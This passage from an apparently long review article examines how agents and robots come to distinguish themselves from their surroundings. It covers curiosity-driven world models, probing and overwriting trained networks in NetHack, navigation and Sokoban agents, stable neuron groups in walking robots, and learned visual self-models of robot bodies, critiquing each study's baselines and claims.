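At first the agent moved almost at random and rarely came near an object. The world model's error fell as the model learned how the agent's own movements changed the view. The error then rose again because the agent had begun to seek out objects, whose behaviour was harder to infer. *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2018) reports the same order. When the room held two objects, the agent later started to bring them together if the self-model predicted 40 steps ahead, but not if it predicted only five.

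Haber and colleagues' comparisons with other agents suggest that the agent did not have to understand its own movement before it could attend to objects, even though the two came in that order.

| | Agent that seeks errors | Agent that acts at random | Agent that seeks errors, with an untrained encoder in its world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct about its own forward movement, no object in reach | 95.3% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
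| Correct about the force on an object | 51.1% | 42.1% | 33.1% |
| Frames with an object in view and in reach | 61.1% | 0.40% | 47.9% |

The agent that acted at random learned about its own movement just as well, so seeking errors wasn't necessary for that. The agent with the untrained encoder learned much less about its own movement, yet it still had an object in reach in nearly half of all frames. Learning about own movement probably came first because it was easier and because early experience contained almost nothing else.

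Seeking errors improved what the agent learned about objects. A simple classifier trained on its visual features recognised which of 16 objects was in view 28.5% of the time, compared with 12.3% using features from the agent that acted at random.

Like other forms of curiosity, the method is vulnerable to errors that never go away. If the agent presses an object straight into the floor, the object doesn't move, and no model could infer the force from the images. The agent may then keep pressing because the error stays high. A version that predicted its own codes, like the model of Pathak and others, was meant to avoid this, but Haber and colleagues were unsure that it fully did.

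Their self-model predicts how badly another of the agent's networks will do, so it models the agent's internal state. It does not identify the agent's body or mark which changes the agent caused. Part of that distinction was already built into the outputs, since two numbers controlled the agent's own movement and six others controlled the forces on each object.

### Testing each input for control

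Pivovarov and Shumsky (2025), in *MARTI-5*, offer a more direct method, which looks for the agent among its inputs. Their program plays the Atari games *Pong* and *Breakout* without a neural network. Instead of the screen, it reads the 128 bytes of the game's memory, where a single number may hold the position of the paddle. It picks out the tenth of these numbers that change most and tests each one by calculating

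log₂ [ P(w′ | a, w) / P(w′ | w) ]

where w is the number's present value and w′ its next value. This measures how many bits the action adds to the prediction. If the average over several thousand steps is at least one bit, the program treats that number as part of itself. It then decides which situation it wants to reach and chooses the action most likely to move its own part to the right place.

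Unlike selectivity, this test compares predictions with and without the action, so it correctly rejects blue. But the fixed threshold works poorly for agents with few outputs. On the grid, if red is away from the walls and the player presses the five keys at random, knowing the key adds about 1.4 bits to the prediction of red's column. If each key does nothing three times in ten, knowing the key adds only about 0.8 bits, and red fails the test. With two keys, knowing the key can't add more than one bit on average, so a single unreliable key would make the program reject its own block.

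After 50,000 games, MARTI-5 lost *Pong* by 11.5 points on average. An earlier version without self-detection lost by 15.8, and random play by 20.4. This suggests that finding the paddle helped, provided no other change between the versions explains the improvement. MARTI-5 beat the human average in *Breakout*, 50 to 31, but not in *Pong*, where the listed human average is a loss by 3 points, although Pivovarov and Shumsky claim it did so in both games. DQN, a standard neural network method from 2015 with no separate mechanism for finding itself, won *Pong* by 20 points and scored 168 in *Breakout*.

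An agent can therefore play these games very well even if researchers don't require it to distinguish itself from its surroundings. In all the designs described here, researchers did require some such distinction, through the objective, the structure of the network or a test for control. The success of these designs shows that agents can learn this distinction, and the example of the robot arm among distractions shows that it can be useful, but these results are not evidence that an agent trained only to win would learn it too.

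Most of these methods also learn a permanent answer to which part of the input the agent controls. AC-State's encoder processes one frame at a time, and Ego-Foresight's encoder receives a few frames but not the actions that led to them. If the colours changed between games, neither encoder's input would be enough to identify which block the keys now controlled. MARTI-5 could in principle repeat its test, but this would take several thousand steps, whereas a player who matches movements to key presses can usually find the right block among eight in three steps.

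## What is found inside agents trained only on tasks

Most agents learn from a reward for reaching a place or solving a puzzle, without being explicitly trained to model themselves. If their networks come to distinguish the agent from its surroundings, this is a by-product of learning the task. Performing the task well can't show whether a network makes that distinction, so researchers examine the trained network. They read information out of it, overwrite that information, or damage part of the network and see what the agent can no longer do.

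### Reading, overwriting and damaging a network

To build a probe, a researcher runs the trained agent and records two things at each step: the activations of its network, which form a list of numbers g, and the fact of interest, such as which column red is in. She then trains a small classifier to predict the fact from the activations and tests it on new recordings. A linear probe, the simplest kind, has a list of weights wₖ for each possible answer k. It calculates a score for each answer,

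lₖ = wₖ · g

and chooses the answer with the highest score. A linear probe can do very little work of its own, so if it succeeds, the network has probably done most of the work already.

A probe's accuracy should be judged against a baseline. Random guessing among eight columns is right 12.5% of the time, but if red spends half its time in column 1, a probe that always predicts "column 1" is right half the time. A probe trained on the agent's raw input is a better baseline, and a probe trained on an untrained network is often better still, since even random weights combine inputs and preserve some information about them. A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because the network may hold the information in a form that the probe can't read.

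The researcher can test whether the agent uses the information by overwriting it, adding a different answer's weights to the activations. She should also try adding random numbers of the same overall size, since any large disturbance may change what an agent does.

Researchers can test whether an agent relies on a group of neurons by freezing or damaging the group. To freeze it, they hold the weights leading into it constant while the rest of the network learns something new. If learning still goes well, the group was either useful as it was or not needed. To damage it, they replace its learned weights with random values. If performance drops, the agent was relying on the group. Neither test shows what the neurons represent. For example, damaging neurons that detect the edges of blocks would ruin an agent's play on the grid, even if those neurons contained no information about which block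 the keys control.

### Where the agent is

In *Probing for consciousness in machines*, Immertreu, Schilling and colleagues (2025) used probes to test whether an agent represented its own position. They were testing for a self-model and a world model, which the neurologist Antonio Damasio considers necessary for a basic form of consciousness. They stress that finding both would not show that an agent is conscious.

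Their agents played levels of the dungeon game *NetHack*, each a room of 15 by 15 squares. The agent received a reward for reaching a staircase and a small penalty for every step. Some rooms contained monsters, hidden traps that teleported the agent to a random square, or both. For each agent, the researchers trained probes on 200,000 recorded steps and tested them on another 30,000.

In the first version, the agent's input showed the whole room, including the agent's own position. Even so, probes in the room with only traps identified the agent's row or column just 8 to 9% of the time, slightly above the 6.7% expected from guessing. In the room with traps and monsters, they did so 25 to 35% of the time. The agent's position was available in both rooms, so the low scores mainly show that a failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing.

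A later version gave the agent a memory but showed it only the 5 by 5 squares around it. The researchers left out positions near the walls, so that no single view could reveal where the agent was. The probes were right 25 to 67% of the time, depending on the room and the type of probe, compared with 9.1% for guessing. When the agent saw only 3 by 3 squares, the probes were right 28 to 60% of the time, compared with 7.7% for guessing. An agent on bare floor has to work out its location by combining something it saw earlier, such as a wall, with how it has moved since.

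These results are good evidence that the memory contains information about position, but guessing is a weak baseline. An agent that walks between random points crosses the middle of a room more often than the sides, so always answering "the middle" would beat 9.1%, though probably not by enough to explain 67%. Immertreu and colleagues did not run their probes on an untrained network or alter the activations to see whether the agent would act as if it were somewhere else. They propose the second test for future work.

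It's also unclear whether position in a room belongs to a self-model or a world model. Immertreu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to tell the two apart. In the versions with a small view, the agent is always at the centre of what it sees, so it never has to find out which object it is, only where the centre of its view lies in the room.

### Collisions and maps in a blind agent

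Blind agents provide stronger evidence. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to navigate digital copies of real houses without sight, touch or hearing. An agent had four actions, or 2 bits per step: move forward 25 centimetres, turn left 10 degrees, turn right 10 degrees, and stop. Its only inputs were its position and heading relative to its starting point, the location of the goal, and its previous action. The reward depended on getting closer to the goal and stopping there, and the network had no component designed for maps.

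The agents reached the goal 95% of the time in houses that were new to them. Their path efficiency averaged 63%, where a success scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken, and a failure scores zero. The researchers also programmed a simple agent that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits. It always reached the goal, but its efficiency was only 46%, even though the researchers told it which way to turn at each wall.

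The agents had no collision sensor, but they could detect a collision when a forward move barely changed their position, as in the comparator model. A linear probe of the network's memory could identify with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. Ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96% accuracy. A plot of these ten numbers showed four clusters: one for collisions, one for unobstructed forward moves and two for turns.

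This suggests the network had learned to register when its own action failed. But Wijmans and colleagues compared the probe's accuracy only with the 50% expected from random guessing. If collisions are uncommon, always answering "no collision" would do better than that. An untrained memory that received the same actions and positions might also contain much of the information the probe needed.

The evidence for a map is better controlled. Agents without memory almost never reached the goal, and performance improved with longer memory, up to about a thousand steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average. To find out what the memory contained, the researchers let one agent complete a route, then copied its final memory into a second agent that had to travel the same route. The second agent had learned to use such memories in other houses.

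The second agent's efficiency was 85%, compared with 63% for the first. About 13 percentage points of this gain came from the copied memory, because a second agent that started with an empty memory was that much less efficient. The rest arose partly because the researchers left out the routes that the first agent had failed to complete. Copying the memory of an untrained network that had been led along the same path helped no more than starting with an empty memory, so the 13 points come from something the first agent had learned to store.

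That information was more than a list of moves, because it helped just as much when the second agent had to travel from the goal back to the start. The second agent also skipped detours and sometimes crossed floor the first had never touched. When the researchers trained another network to draw the floor plan from the memory, its drawings overlapped with the true plan by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained network. It could often draw places the agent had not visited, such as the far wall of a corridor, though for this it also had to rely on what houses are usually like.

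The result did not carry over clearly to agents with a depth camera. By the same measure of overlap, an untrained network's memory gave slightly better floor plans than a trained one's (42.9% against 40.1%). By another measure, which gives free and blocked space equal weight, the trained network did better (61.8% against 53.1%). An agent that can see the next doorway has less need to remember it, and Wijmans and colleagues suggest that agents build maps when their senses are too poor for an easier solution.

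The transplant shows that a map-like record can form in an agent that wasn't explicitly trained to build one. It doesn't show that the agent had to distinguish itself from the world. The agent had to learn which parts of the house blocked its movement, but it never had to work out whether it had caused a change, because nothing else in the houses moved and its sensors supplied its position and heading.

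### Plans for the player and plans for the boxes

*Sokoban* is a puzzle game in which the player moves up, down, left or right around a small board and must push four boxes onto four targets. A box can't be pulled, so one bad push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The player and a box have the same relation as red and yellow in the grid with four blocks.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game from rewards alone. "Model-free" means that the network's designers gave it no explicit world model. Its memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the 8 by 8 board, and the network updates these numbers three times before every move.

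The researchers looked for two kinds of information about each square. One was whether the player would later step onto the square and, if so, from which direction. The other was whether the player would later push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction. Each question has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". The researchers could determine the correct answers only after the agent had finished the level.

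Plain accuracy is misleading here because the right answer for most squares is "never". If "never" were right for 80% of squares, a probe that always gave that answer would be 80% accurate. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which averages a probe's scores on each of the five answers. The same probe would score only 0.18 out of 1 on this measure.

Probes that read the network's 32 numbers for a single square did far better than probes that read the same square, or a 3 by 3 patch around it, from the raw board. This comparison somewhat favours the network, since its numbers for one square can combine information from much of the board. An untrained network would have been a fairer baseline.

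Overwriting gives stronger evidence. The researchers built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which the player could push one box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short one. They then added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short way and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long way. This is how often the agent then solved the level by the long way:

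| Layer overwritten | Player's path, probe weights | Player's path, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights diverted the agent surprisingly often, and their success varied a lot from one set to another, so the comparison with them was necessary. The difference is still large, especially in the last layer. The network contains information about where the player and the boxes will go, and changing this information changes where they go.

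When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before its first move, its plans became more accurate with each update of the memory. Plans often grew forwards from a box and backwards from a target until the two parts met. Sometimes the agent first planned a short route that would have blocked a corridor, then replaced that route with a longer one that worked. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent plans by predicting and evaluating the results of its actions.

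Several findings suggest that the plans for the player and the boxes are at least partly separate, although the researchers treat them as parts of one combined plan. The researchers used different probe weights to read and steer each of them, and the plans for boxes contain fewer mistakes than those for the player. The network also planned routes for boxes on boards from which the researchers had removed the player, though on some of these boards the plan later disappeared. A full test of separation would change the player's plan and check that the boxes' plans stay the same. The steering experiments instead measured how often the agent solved the level by the intended route.

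On the boards without a player, the network planned for the boxes as usual, even though nobody could push them. Its plans for boxes evidently don't depend on a check that it controls anything on the board. Training never required such a check, because every level contained a player's piece that always looked the same.

The plan for the player's path contains information about the agent's future actions, so it meets part of the definition of a self-model of outputs. But the overwriting results suggest it is closer to an intention than to a self-prediction, because it helps cause the moves it describes. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network with a different design and preliminary results from a simple version of *Pac-Man*. They say it remains an open question whether networks in general learn to plan in environments in general.

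### A stable group of neurons in walking robots

In the experiments on position, maps and plans, the researchers chose a fact and looked for it. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, started instead from a property that a self should have. They argue that the agent itself is the part that stays the same across everything it does, so they looked for a part of the network that changes little when a robot moves on to a new task.

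Their main robot was a simulated quadruped with two motorised joints per leg, which gives its network eight outputs. It went through 50 cycles of learning to walk, then to "wiggle" (turn on the spot), then to "bob" (hop). At each switch the researchers kept the network that controlled the robot and changed only the reward. The main experiment had ten runs. In eight control runs the robot learned only to walk, for the same number of training phases. In other control runs it learned only to wiggle or only to bob.

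The researchers identified the stable group in four steps:

- They fed the same set of sensor readings, drawn from all three behaviours, to every saved copy of the network and recorded the activation of each neuron. They left out neurons that hardly responded.
- For each pair of neurons in a layer, they calculated how similarly the two responded across these readings, on a scale from 0 to 1. They linked two neurons if the similarity was at least 0.7.
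- They defined a group as all the neurons connected through such links, directly or through others. They called the largest group in each layer the "self" and pooled all the remaining neurons as "task" neurons.
- They matched each neuron before a switch of task with its closest counterpart afterwards, and gave the pair a persistence score. Half of this score measures how similarly the two neurons respond, and the other half how similar their links to the other neurons are.

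The "self" group is defined only as the largest group of neurons, so the definition doesn't guarantee that it persists. In the robots that kept changing tasks, this group grew over the early cycles to about 80 neurons in the first layer and 30 in the second. Across 916 switches, the task neurons changed by an average of 16.9 percentage points more than the "self" group. In the robots that only walked, the largest group stayed small. It was hardly more stable than the other neurons in the first layer and only modestly more stable in the second.

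The gap varied little across switches, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. The researchers calculate an extremely small p-value but rightly warn against taking it literally, because the 916 switches come from only ten runs and neighbouring switches are not independent. The pattern held for different network sizes and across a broad middle range of similarity thresholds. It also appeared in a six-legged robot with 18 outputs and in a robot arm with four outputs that learned tasks such as hammering and closing a window.

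Part of the gap may arise because the score tends to be higher for large groups. A neuron in a group of 80 has many strong links, so its pattern of links stays recognisable if a few of them change, whereas the same few changes would alter most of the strong links of a neuron in a group of three. Comparison with the robots that only walked can't rule out this explanation, because their largest groups were small. Comparing robots from separate runs, which share no history, would help test it. If the largest group still scored just as far above the rest, the gap would not be a sign of continuity within one robot.

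Jhunjhunwala and colleagues tested whether the "self" neurons mattered for learning by freezing or damaging equal numbers of "self" and task neurons as a robot moved on to a new behaviour. They compared runs that were otherwise matched.

| | Freezing | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs of runs | 594 | 504 |
| Better outcome when the researchers | froze "self" neurons | damaged task neurons |
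| Median advantage | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Mean advantage | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| Resamples that agree | 92.7% | 91.3% |

The last row comes from bootstrapping, in which the researchers repeatedly drew random samples from their pairs of runs and checked whether the effect had the same direction. Both figures are below the commonly required 95%. A second analysis, which ranked the results within each type of switch to reduce the influence of differences in reward scale, gave over 99% for both tests. The direction of the effects is therefore fairly well supported, but the effects are small.

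Damaging equal numbers of neurons also affects a larger share of the smaller group. The researchers damaged up to 40 neurons per layer in each group, or as many as the smaller group contained if that was fewer. In the second layer, where the "self" group had about 30 neurons and the task group about 80, this would typically destroy the whole "self" group but less than half of the task group. The larger drop in performance might partly reflect this difference.

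### Whether the stable group is a self

The quadruped's tasks had much more in common than the agent itself, although Jhunjhunwala and colleagues reason that the agent is the only thing all the tasks share. The robot always moved on the same flat ground, with the same gravity and friction, in the same simulator. Its sensor readings and motor commands kept the same format, and the rewards for all three tasks discouraged jerky or wasteful movement. A group of neurons that encoded how hard the ground pushes back would be just as stable as one that encoded the length of the legs.

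Testing the other robots doesn't solve this problem, because each also kept the same body and physics throughout a run. Reversing the experiment, by changing the body and keeping the tasks, would help. For example, a robot could learn to walk with legs of several lengths in turn. Changing only gravity and friction would test the competing explanation.

| What changes between training phases | If the group encodes the body | If it encodes the physics | If it holds generally useful features |
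|---|---|---|---|
| The task (the existing experiment) | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| The body | Reorganises | Stable | Mostly stable |
| Gravity and friction | Stable | Reorganises | Mostly stable |

The results might be less tidy than this, since how a leg responds to a motor depends on both its weight and gravity. Walking on shorter legs is also a slightly different task. Swapping the joints that two of the network's outputs drive would be a cleaner change, because it would leave the robot's shape, the physics and the reward the same.

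Changing the body would also let researchers use probes. They can't train a probe to read leg length from a robot's network if the legs are always the same length, because the probe would have only one answer to learn. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues describe the stable group as a reusable representation of the body, but they didn't read any fact about the body from it. Researchers can compare an explicit body model with the real body.

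They respond to the possibility that the group is merely a "generic shared backbone", a set of features that happen to be useful for many tasks. In their view, a self must remain stable as behaviour changes and must also help the same body to act, and a generic backbone would meet only the first condition. They take the freezing and damage tests as evidence that the group meets both.

This reply doesn't work, because features useful for many tasks would also help the body to act. Freezing them would do little harm, since they already suit the new task, and damaging them would do more harm. The tests would give the same results for neurons that encode gravity, or that combine noisy sensor readings into a clean estimate of speed. As Jhunjhunwala and colleagues themselves point out, multi-task learning researchers have long known that networks trained on several tasks develop shared features.

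They call the group a minimal self in the sense of continuity through change in the same body, and don't claim self-awareness or consciousness. They acknowledge that neurons that respond alike may have different functions, and that more direct tests should establish whether particular groups are necessary or sufficient. They also suggest studying robots whose bodies people repair, extend or reconfigure. Until someone does this, the experiment is reasonable evidence that changing tasks produces a stable shared core, but weak evidence that this core represents the robot.

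### Changing the width of the channel

All of these agents have few outputs, but none of the experiments isolates the effect of having few. Immertreu and colleagues came closest when, after their first version, they reduced the agent's moves from eight directions to four, expecting simpler and more precise internal representations. But they also narrowed the agent's view and gave it a memory, so the change in the probes' accuracy can't be attributed to the number of moves.

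Jhunjhunwala and colleagues studied three robots, which had four, eight and 18 outputs. All three developed a stable group, which suggests that such a group doesn't require a particular number of outputs. The robots also differed in their bodies, tasks and networks, and the researchers used a different similarity threshold for each, so little can be learned about the effect of the number of outputs by comparing the sizes of the groups.

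Wijmans and colleagues compared two kinds of agent that had the same four actions but different inputs. The map was easier to detect in the agents that sensed less, although the two kinds also differed in their networks and training data. An agent's limited senses may therefore affect what it stores at least as much as its small number of actions.

A controlled experiment would have to change the width without changing the agent's reach. Suppose red moves around a loop of eight cells and the player has the keys "left", "right" and "stay". If the experimenter removes "left", red can still get to every cell, though it may need up to seven steps instead of four. On a row with walls at both ends, removing "left" would also reduce the agent's reach, since red could never go back. Any change in the network might then be due to the smaller width or the smaller reach.

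Adding five keys that do nothing would increase the width from three options to eight, and the maximum from 1.6 to 3 bits per step, without letting the player do anything new. If the network changed, that would show that the number of options matters in itself, not only the amount of control they provide. Locking one of a robot's joints is a less clean test, because it also changes the body and usually reduces the robot's reach.

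In each case, the experimenter could let the colours change between games, probe the agent for which block the keys control, using an untrained network as a baseline, and then overwrite that information in the agent. She should compare agents at equal skill as well as after equal training, because the block takes longer to identify when the keys convey less information. If agents with fewer keys learned more slowly but ended up with the same representation, the number of keys would affect only the speed of learning. If some of them reached the same skill without that representation, having fewer keys would have allowed them to get by with simpler habits.

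## Robots that learn a model of their own body

Finding a stable group of neurons in a walking robot's network doesn't reveal what those neurons represent. Roboticists can avoid this problem by training a separate self-model to predict something specific about the robot's body, such as where its hand will be at given joint angles. They can then measure how far off the prediction is on the real robot. In a 2026 study, a humanoid robot also had to work out which of two visible bodies was its own.

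### Movements that separate rival models

A team at Cornell University built an influential early example in 2006. Their robot had four legs and eight motorised joints, but no description of how its parts fitted together. Its only evidence about its own shape came from two sensors that measured how far its main body tilted. Sensors in the joints merely confirmed that the motors had reached the commanded angles. The robot repeated a cycle of three steps:

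- It made a movement, at first a random one, and recorded the tilt.
- A program searched for 15 candidate bodies, each a small physical simulation, that would have tilted in much the same way.
- The program then searched for the movement on which the candidates' predictions disagreed most, and the robot made that movement next.

Suppose some candidate models have a leg joined to the main body, while others have the same leg joined to another leg. A movement that would tilt every candidate by ten degrees can't distinguish between them. If a movement would tilt some by five degrees and the rest by 25, one measurement of the robot's tilt can rule out a whole group.

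After 16 movements, the program took the best candidate and searched in simulation for a way to walk forwards. The researchers compared this method with two versions that used random movements and about the same amount of computing, and ran each version 30 times.

| | Movements chosen for disagreement | Random movements, modelled after each one | Random movements, modelled at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
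| Runs that found the right arrangement of limbs | 13 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Average error of the body model | 7.3 cm | 9.7 cm | 9.6 cm |
| Average error in the length of a damaged leg | 2.2 cm | 4.6 cm | 5.6 cm |

The difference between 13 and 8 successes could be luck, but the differences in average error are too large to be. Choosing movements clearly helped, although most runs still ended with the wrong arrangement. The program could not check its models against the true body, so the researchers continued with the run whose candidate models agreed most with one another. Agreement was a moderately good guide to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.43 between disagreement and error.

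The damage in the last row came from breaking off the lower part of a leg. The robot repeated the cycle, but the program could now change only the sizes of the limbs, not their arrangement. The robot used the corrected model to find a new gait and kept moving forwards.

Human fetuses may do something similar. Nguyen and colleagues report that fetuses often touch the most sensitive parts of their bodies, such as the mouth, which suggests that they prefer movements that produce more informative sensations.

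### From the position of a hand to the shape of a body

Later robots mostly learned from random movements, made far more of them, and used neural networks instead of explicit simulations. *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019) describes a robot arm with four joints that Robert Kwiatkowski and Hod Lipson built at Columbia University. The arm made about 1,000 random movements, each recorded at 100 points. After less than 35 hours of training, its self-model matched the real arm to within about four centimetres.

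The arm then used the model to pick up objects and drop them into a container. It always succeeded when it could correct its position between steps, but only 44% of the time when it carried out the whole plan without feedback. When the researchers replaced one part with a deformed one, the arm detected the change, retrained its model and did the task almost as well as before.

As the title suggests, Evarts presents this as progress towards self-awareness, but the arm learned a limited forward model. Self-models of this generation predicted only a few quantities, such as the position of the hand. An arm with such a model could plan a path that brought its hand to a cup but drove its elbow into a shelf.

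Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, therefore trained a network to answer a more general question: if the joints were at angles a, how far would the point x be from the surface of the robot? The network computes

distance = F(C(x), K(a))

where C processes the point, K processes the joint angles, and F combines the results. The points with distance zero make up the robot's surface.

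Suppose a rod 30 centimetres long turns about one end, and a point lies 20 centimetres directly above that end. The rod is 20 centimetres from the point when it lies flat, 10 centimetres away at 60 degrees, and touching it at 90 degrees. A program can therefore bring the rod to the point by repeatedly adjusting the angle in whichever direction reduces the distance. The same procedure works for the whole arm, because the network also shows how the distance changes with each joint angle.

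Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained the network on recordings of a randomly moving arm from five depth cameras, which measure the distance to each visible point. The model was accurate to about 1% of the arm's workspace. In simulated tests with an obstacle, it predicted that 95 planned paths would be free of collisions, and 92 of them were.

Learning the whole shape also helped with the older problem of predicting the hand's position. When the researchers reused K for this, the error was 0.5 centimetres, compared with 1.3 centimetres for a network of the same design trained from scratch.

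The robot could also use the model to identify some kinds of damage. The researchers unplugged one motor, leaving its joint stuck at 90 degrees. As in the comparator account, a mismatch between prediction and observation showed that something was wrong. A program then searched for the joint angles that would make the predicted body match the observed one. The best match for the faulty joint was always about 90 degrees, whatever angle the robot had commanded. When the researchers instead attached a plastic stick to the arm, the inferred angles matched the commands but the predicted shape still differed from the observed one, which suggested that the body had changed. Fifty new examples were enough to update the model. However, the researchers had set up the program to consider only these two kinds of change, and only one at a time.

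### Learning from one ordinary camera

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023, final version 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson replaced the five depth cameras with a single ordinary camera. They compare this to a person learning from a mirror.

An outline contains little information about depth, so an arm that leans towards the camera can look almost the same as one that leans away. But because this arm's first two joints turn and tilt everything above them, the camera sees the same posture from many sides, as if it were moving around the arm.

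For every point in space, the network predicts a density σ (whether the robot is there) and a visibility α (whether the camera can see it). The predicted brightness of a pixel is

Σₖ σₖ αₖ

where the sum runs over points along the line of sight through that pixel. Training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and the real outline, so the network never needs a three-dimensional example.

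Hu and colleagues collected 12,000 frames and kept 2,000 for testing. The network predicted the outlines in the test frames more accurately than a program that reused the training image with the most similar joint angles. The arm also used its model to trace a spiral and avoid obstacles, and it updated the model after the researchers replaced a straight part with a bent one.

The method uses some prior knowledge of how the arm moves, despite the paper's claim that it needs none. Its equations include the rotation axes of the first two joints, so the network had to learn only what the other two joints did. Having fewer outputs makes a body much easier to learn by trying it out, because there are fewer combinations of joint angles. In steps of nine degrees, two joints have 441 combinations over their range and four have about 194,000. By the same count, the 29 joints of a humanoid have more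 than 10³⁸.

The arm was also black and blue against a plain background, which made it easy to isolate in the image. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025) tests the method in cluttered and noisy scenes and adds a stage that cleans up the image and separates the robot from its surroundings.

Another problem, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge, is that they measured accuracy in two-dimensional images. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, point out that a model can fit images well without describing the joints accurately. They use images to learn the robot's appearance and which parts move together, but they calculate the joint axes from a few measured positions of the arm's tip. On a real arm with six joints, the median error in the tip's position was 6.4 millimetres, while a calibrated model based on the arm's nominal dimensions had an error of 11.7 millimetres.

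### Which of two bodies is the robot's own

In the single-camera experiments, only the robot moved, so it was obvious which body to model. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, added a second body to the scene. This creates a circular problem, because a robot needs to know which body is its own before it can learn what that body looks like, but it seems to need to know what its body looks like before it can identify it.

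A robot can use timing to identify its own body in a video that shows several. Its joint angles at a given moment should match one of the bodies in the frame from that moment, but they probably won't match any body in a frame from another time. The robot can learn from this difference without anyone labeling the right body.

The robot was a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints, in front of a fixed camera. One network turned its joint angles and heading into a list of 16 numbers. Another did the same for the outline of each body. The similarity sₖ between the robot's state and body k is the product of the two lists, added up item by item. The program then blended the two bodies' lists into one for the whole frame, with weights

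wₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ))

The smaller the constant τ, the more strongly the blend favours the better match. Chen, Gao and colleagues set τ to 0.003, so if the similarities are 0.80 and 0.79, the better match gets 97% of the weight. With τ = 0.3, it would get only 51%.

During training, the program had to match each robot state to the right frame in a group of 32, with the other 31 as negative examples. The person's posture contains no reliable information about the robot's joints, so the network learned to give the robot more weight in the blend, which made the right frame easier to pick out. After training, the program simply chose the body with the higher similarity.

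The robot chose correctly 99.69% of the time in real video when the other body was a human, and 99.50% of the time in simulation when it was an identical robot. Guessing would give 50%.

The identical robot is important because a network could distinguish a robot from a human just by learning what robots look like, ignoring the joint angles. With two identical robots, this would be no better than guessing. The researchers also removed position and size from the outlines, so the network couldn't rely on where a robot stood. It had to match the posture and heading from the sensors with those in the picture.

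However, Chen, Gao and colleagues trained separate networks for the two settings, so the result with two robots can't by itself show how the other network recognised the robot beside a human. They also found that the similarity between the robot's state and its own outline was much higher when both came from the same moment than when they came from different moments. A network that recognised only a generic robot shape couldn't produce this difference.

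The scores also depend somewhat on the settings. Accuracy was 75% with lists of eight numbers and 93% with lists of 32. The reported 99.69% is the validation score of the best settings, so it may be slightly too high.

The researchers gave the same scenes and joint angles to four general vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. These models had not been trained on the task.

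| Method | Beside a human | Beside an identical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 99.69% | 99.50% |
| Trained network that weights both bodies equally | 75.09% | 95.78% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02% | 48.78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.90% | 51.28% |

LLaVA's score fell to chance when appearance no longer helped, so it was probably choosing the body that looked like a robot. The two newer models did slightly better than chance when the robot was shown beside an identical one. The results suggest that these four models couldn't reliably connect a set of joint angles with a visible body without practice. Chen, Gao and colleagues go further than the results support, concluding that such models can't do it. GPT-5.5's score when the robot was shown beside a human is odd, because choosing the robot would have been right every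 time. The low scores may therefore partly reflect how the researchers posed the question.

### One picture instead of several key presses

A player of the grid needs several key presses to find the right block, but the trained humanoid needs only one picture, because a posture combines the positions of many joints. Suppose an outline revealed ten of the 29 joints, each in one of three equally likely positions. Another robot in a random posture would match all ten with a probability of 1/3¹⁰, or about one in 59,000. If the outline revealed only one joint, the other robot would match one time in three, and five independent frames would be needed to reduce the chance of a coincidence to one in 243. A robot with fewer joints would therefore need more time, as would a player with fewer keys.

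The calculation assumes that the other robot moves independently. Chen, Gao and colleagues ensured this by pairing robots from separate simulations at random. The method would fail if the other robot copied every posture, just as the player fails when a pink block copies red perfectly.

The method also differs from the player's because it uses sensed joint angles instead of commands. If someone else raised the robot's arm, the network should still identify the right body. In functional terms, the robot learns which body is its own but not which movements it has caused.

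### How errors of identity damage the body model

Chen, Gao and colleagues trained a model of the robot's shape, much like the single-camera model, on the outlines of the body the program had chosen in each frame. To see how much the choice mattered, they trained further copies after replacing some of the correct outlines with those of the other body. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true outlines as the area inside both divided by the area inside either.

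| Outlines that showed the right body | Overlap with the true outline |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.902 |
| 90% | 0.867 |
| 80% | 0.770 |
| 70% | 0.716 |
| 60% | 0.522 |
| 50% | 0.107 |

The model trained on the robot's own choices also scored 0.902, so the robot's rare mistakes did no measurable harm. As mistakes increased, the predicted body began to include faint traces of the other body.

The sudden collapse at 50% probably happens because a network trained to minimise squared error predicts the average of conflicting examples. If 60% of the outlines are right, a pixel that only the robot covers should get a value of about 0.6. The researchers counted any pixel above 0.5 as part of the body, so most of the robot would be just over that threshold. At 50%, the two bodies are equally likely to be the right one.

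These errors were random, though. If a program always failed in the same situation, such as when the robot raised both arms, the model might learn a badly wrong shape for that posture, even if the program was right 99% of the time overall.

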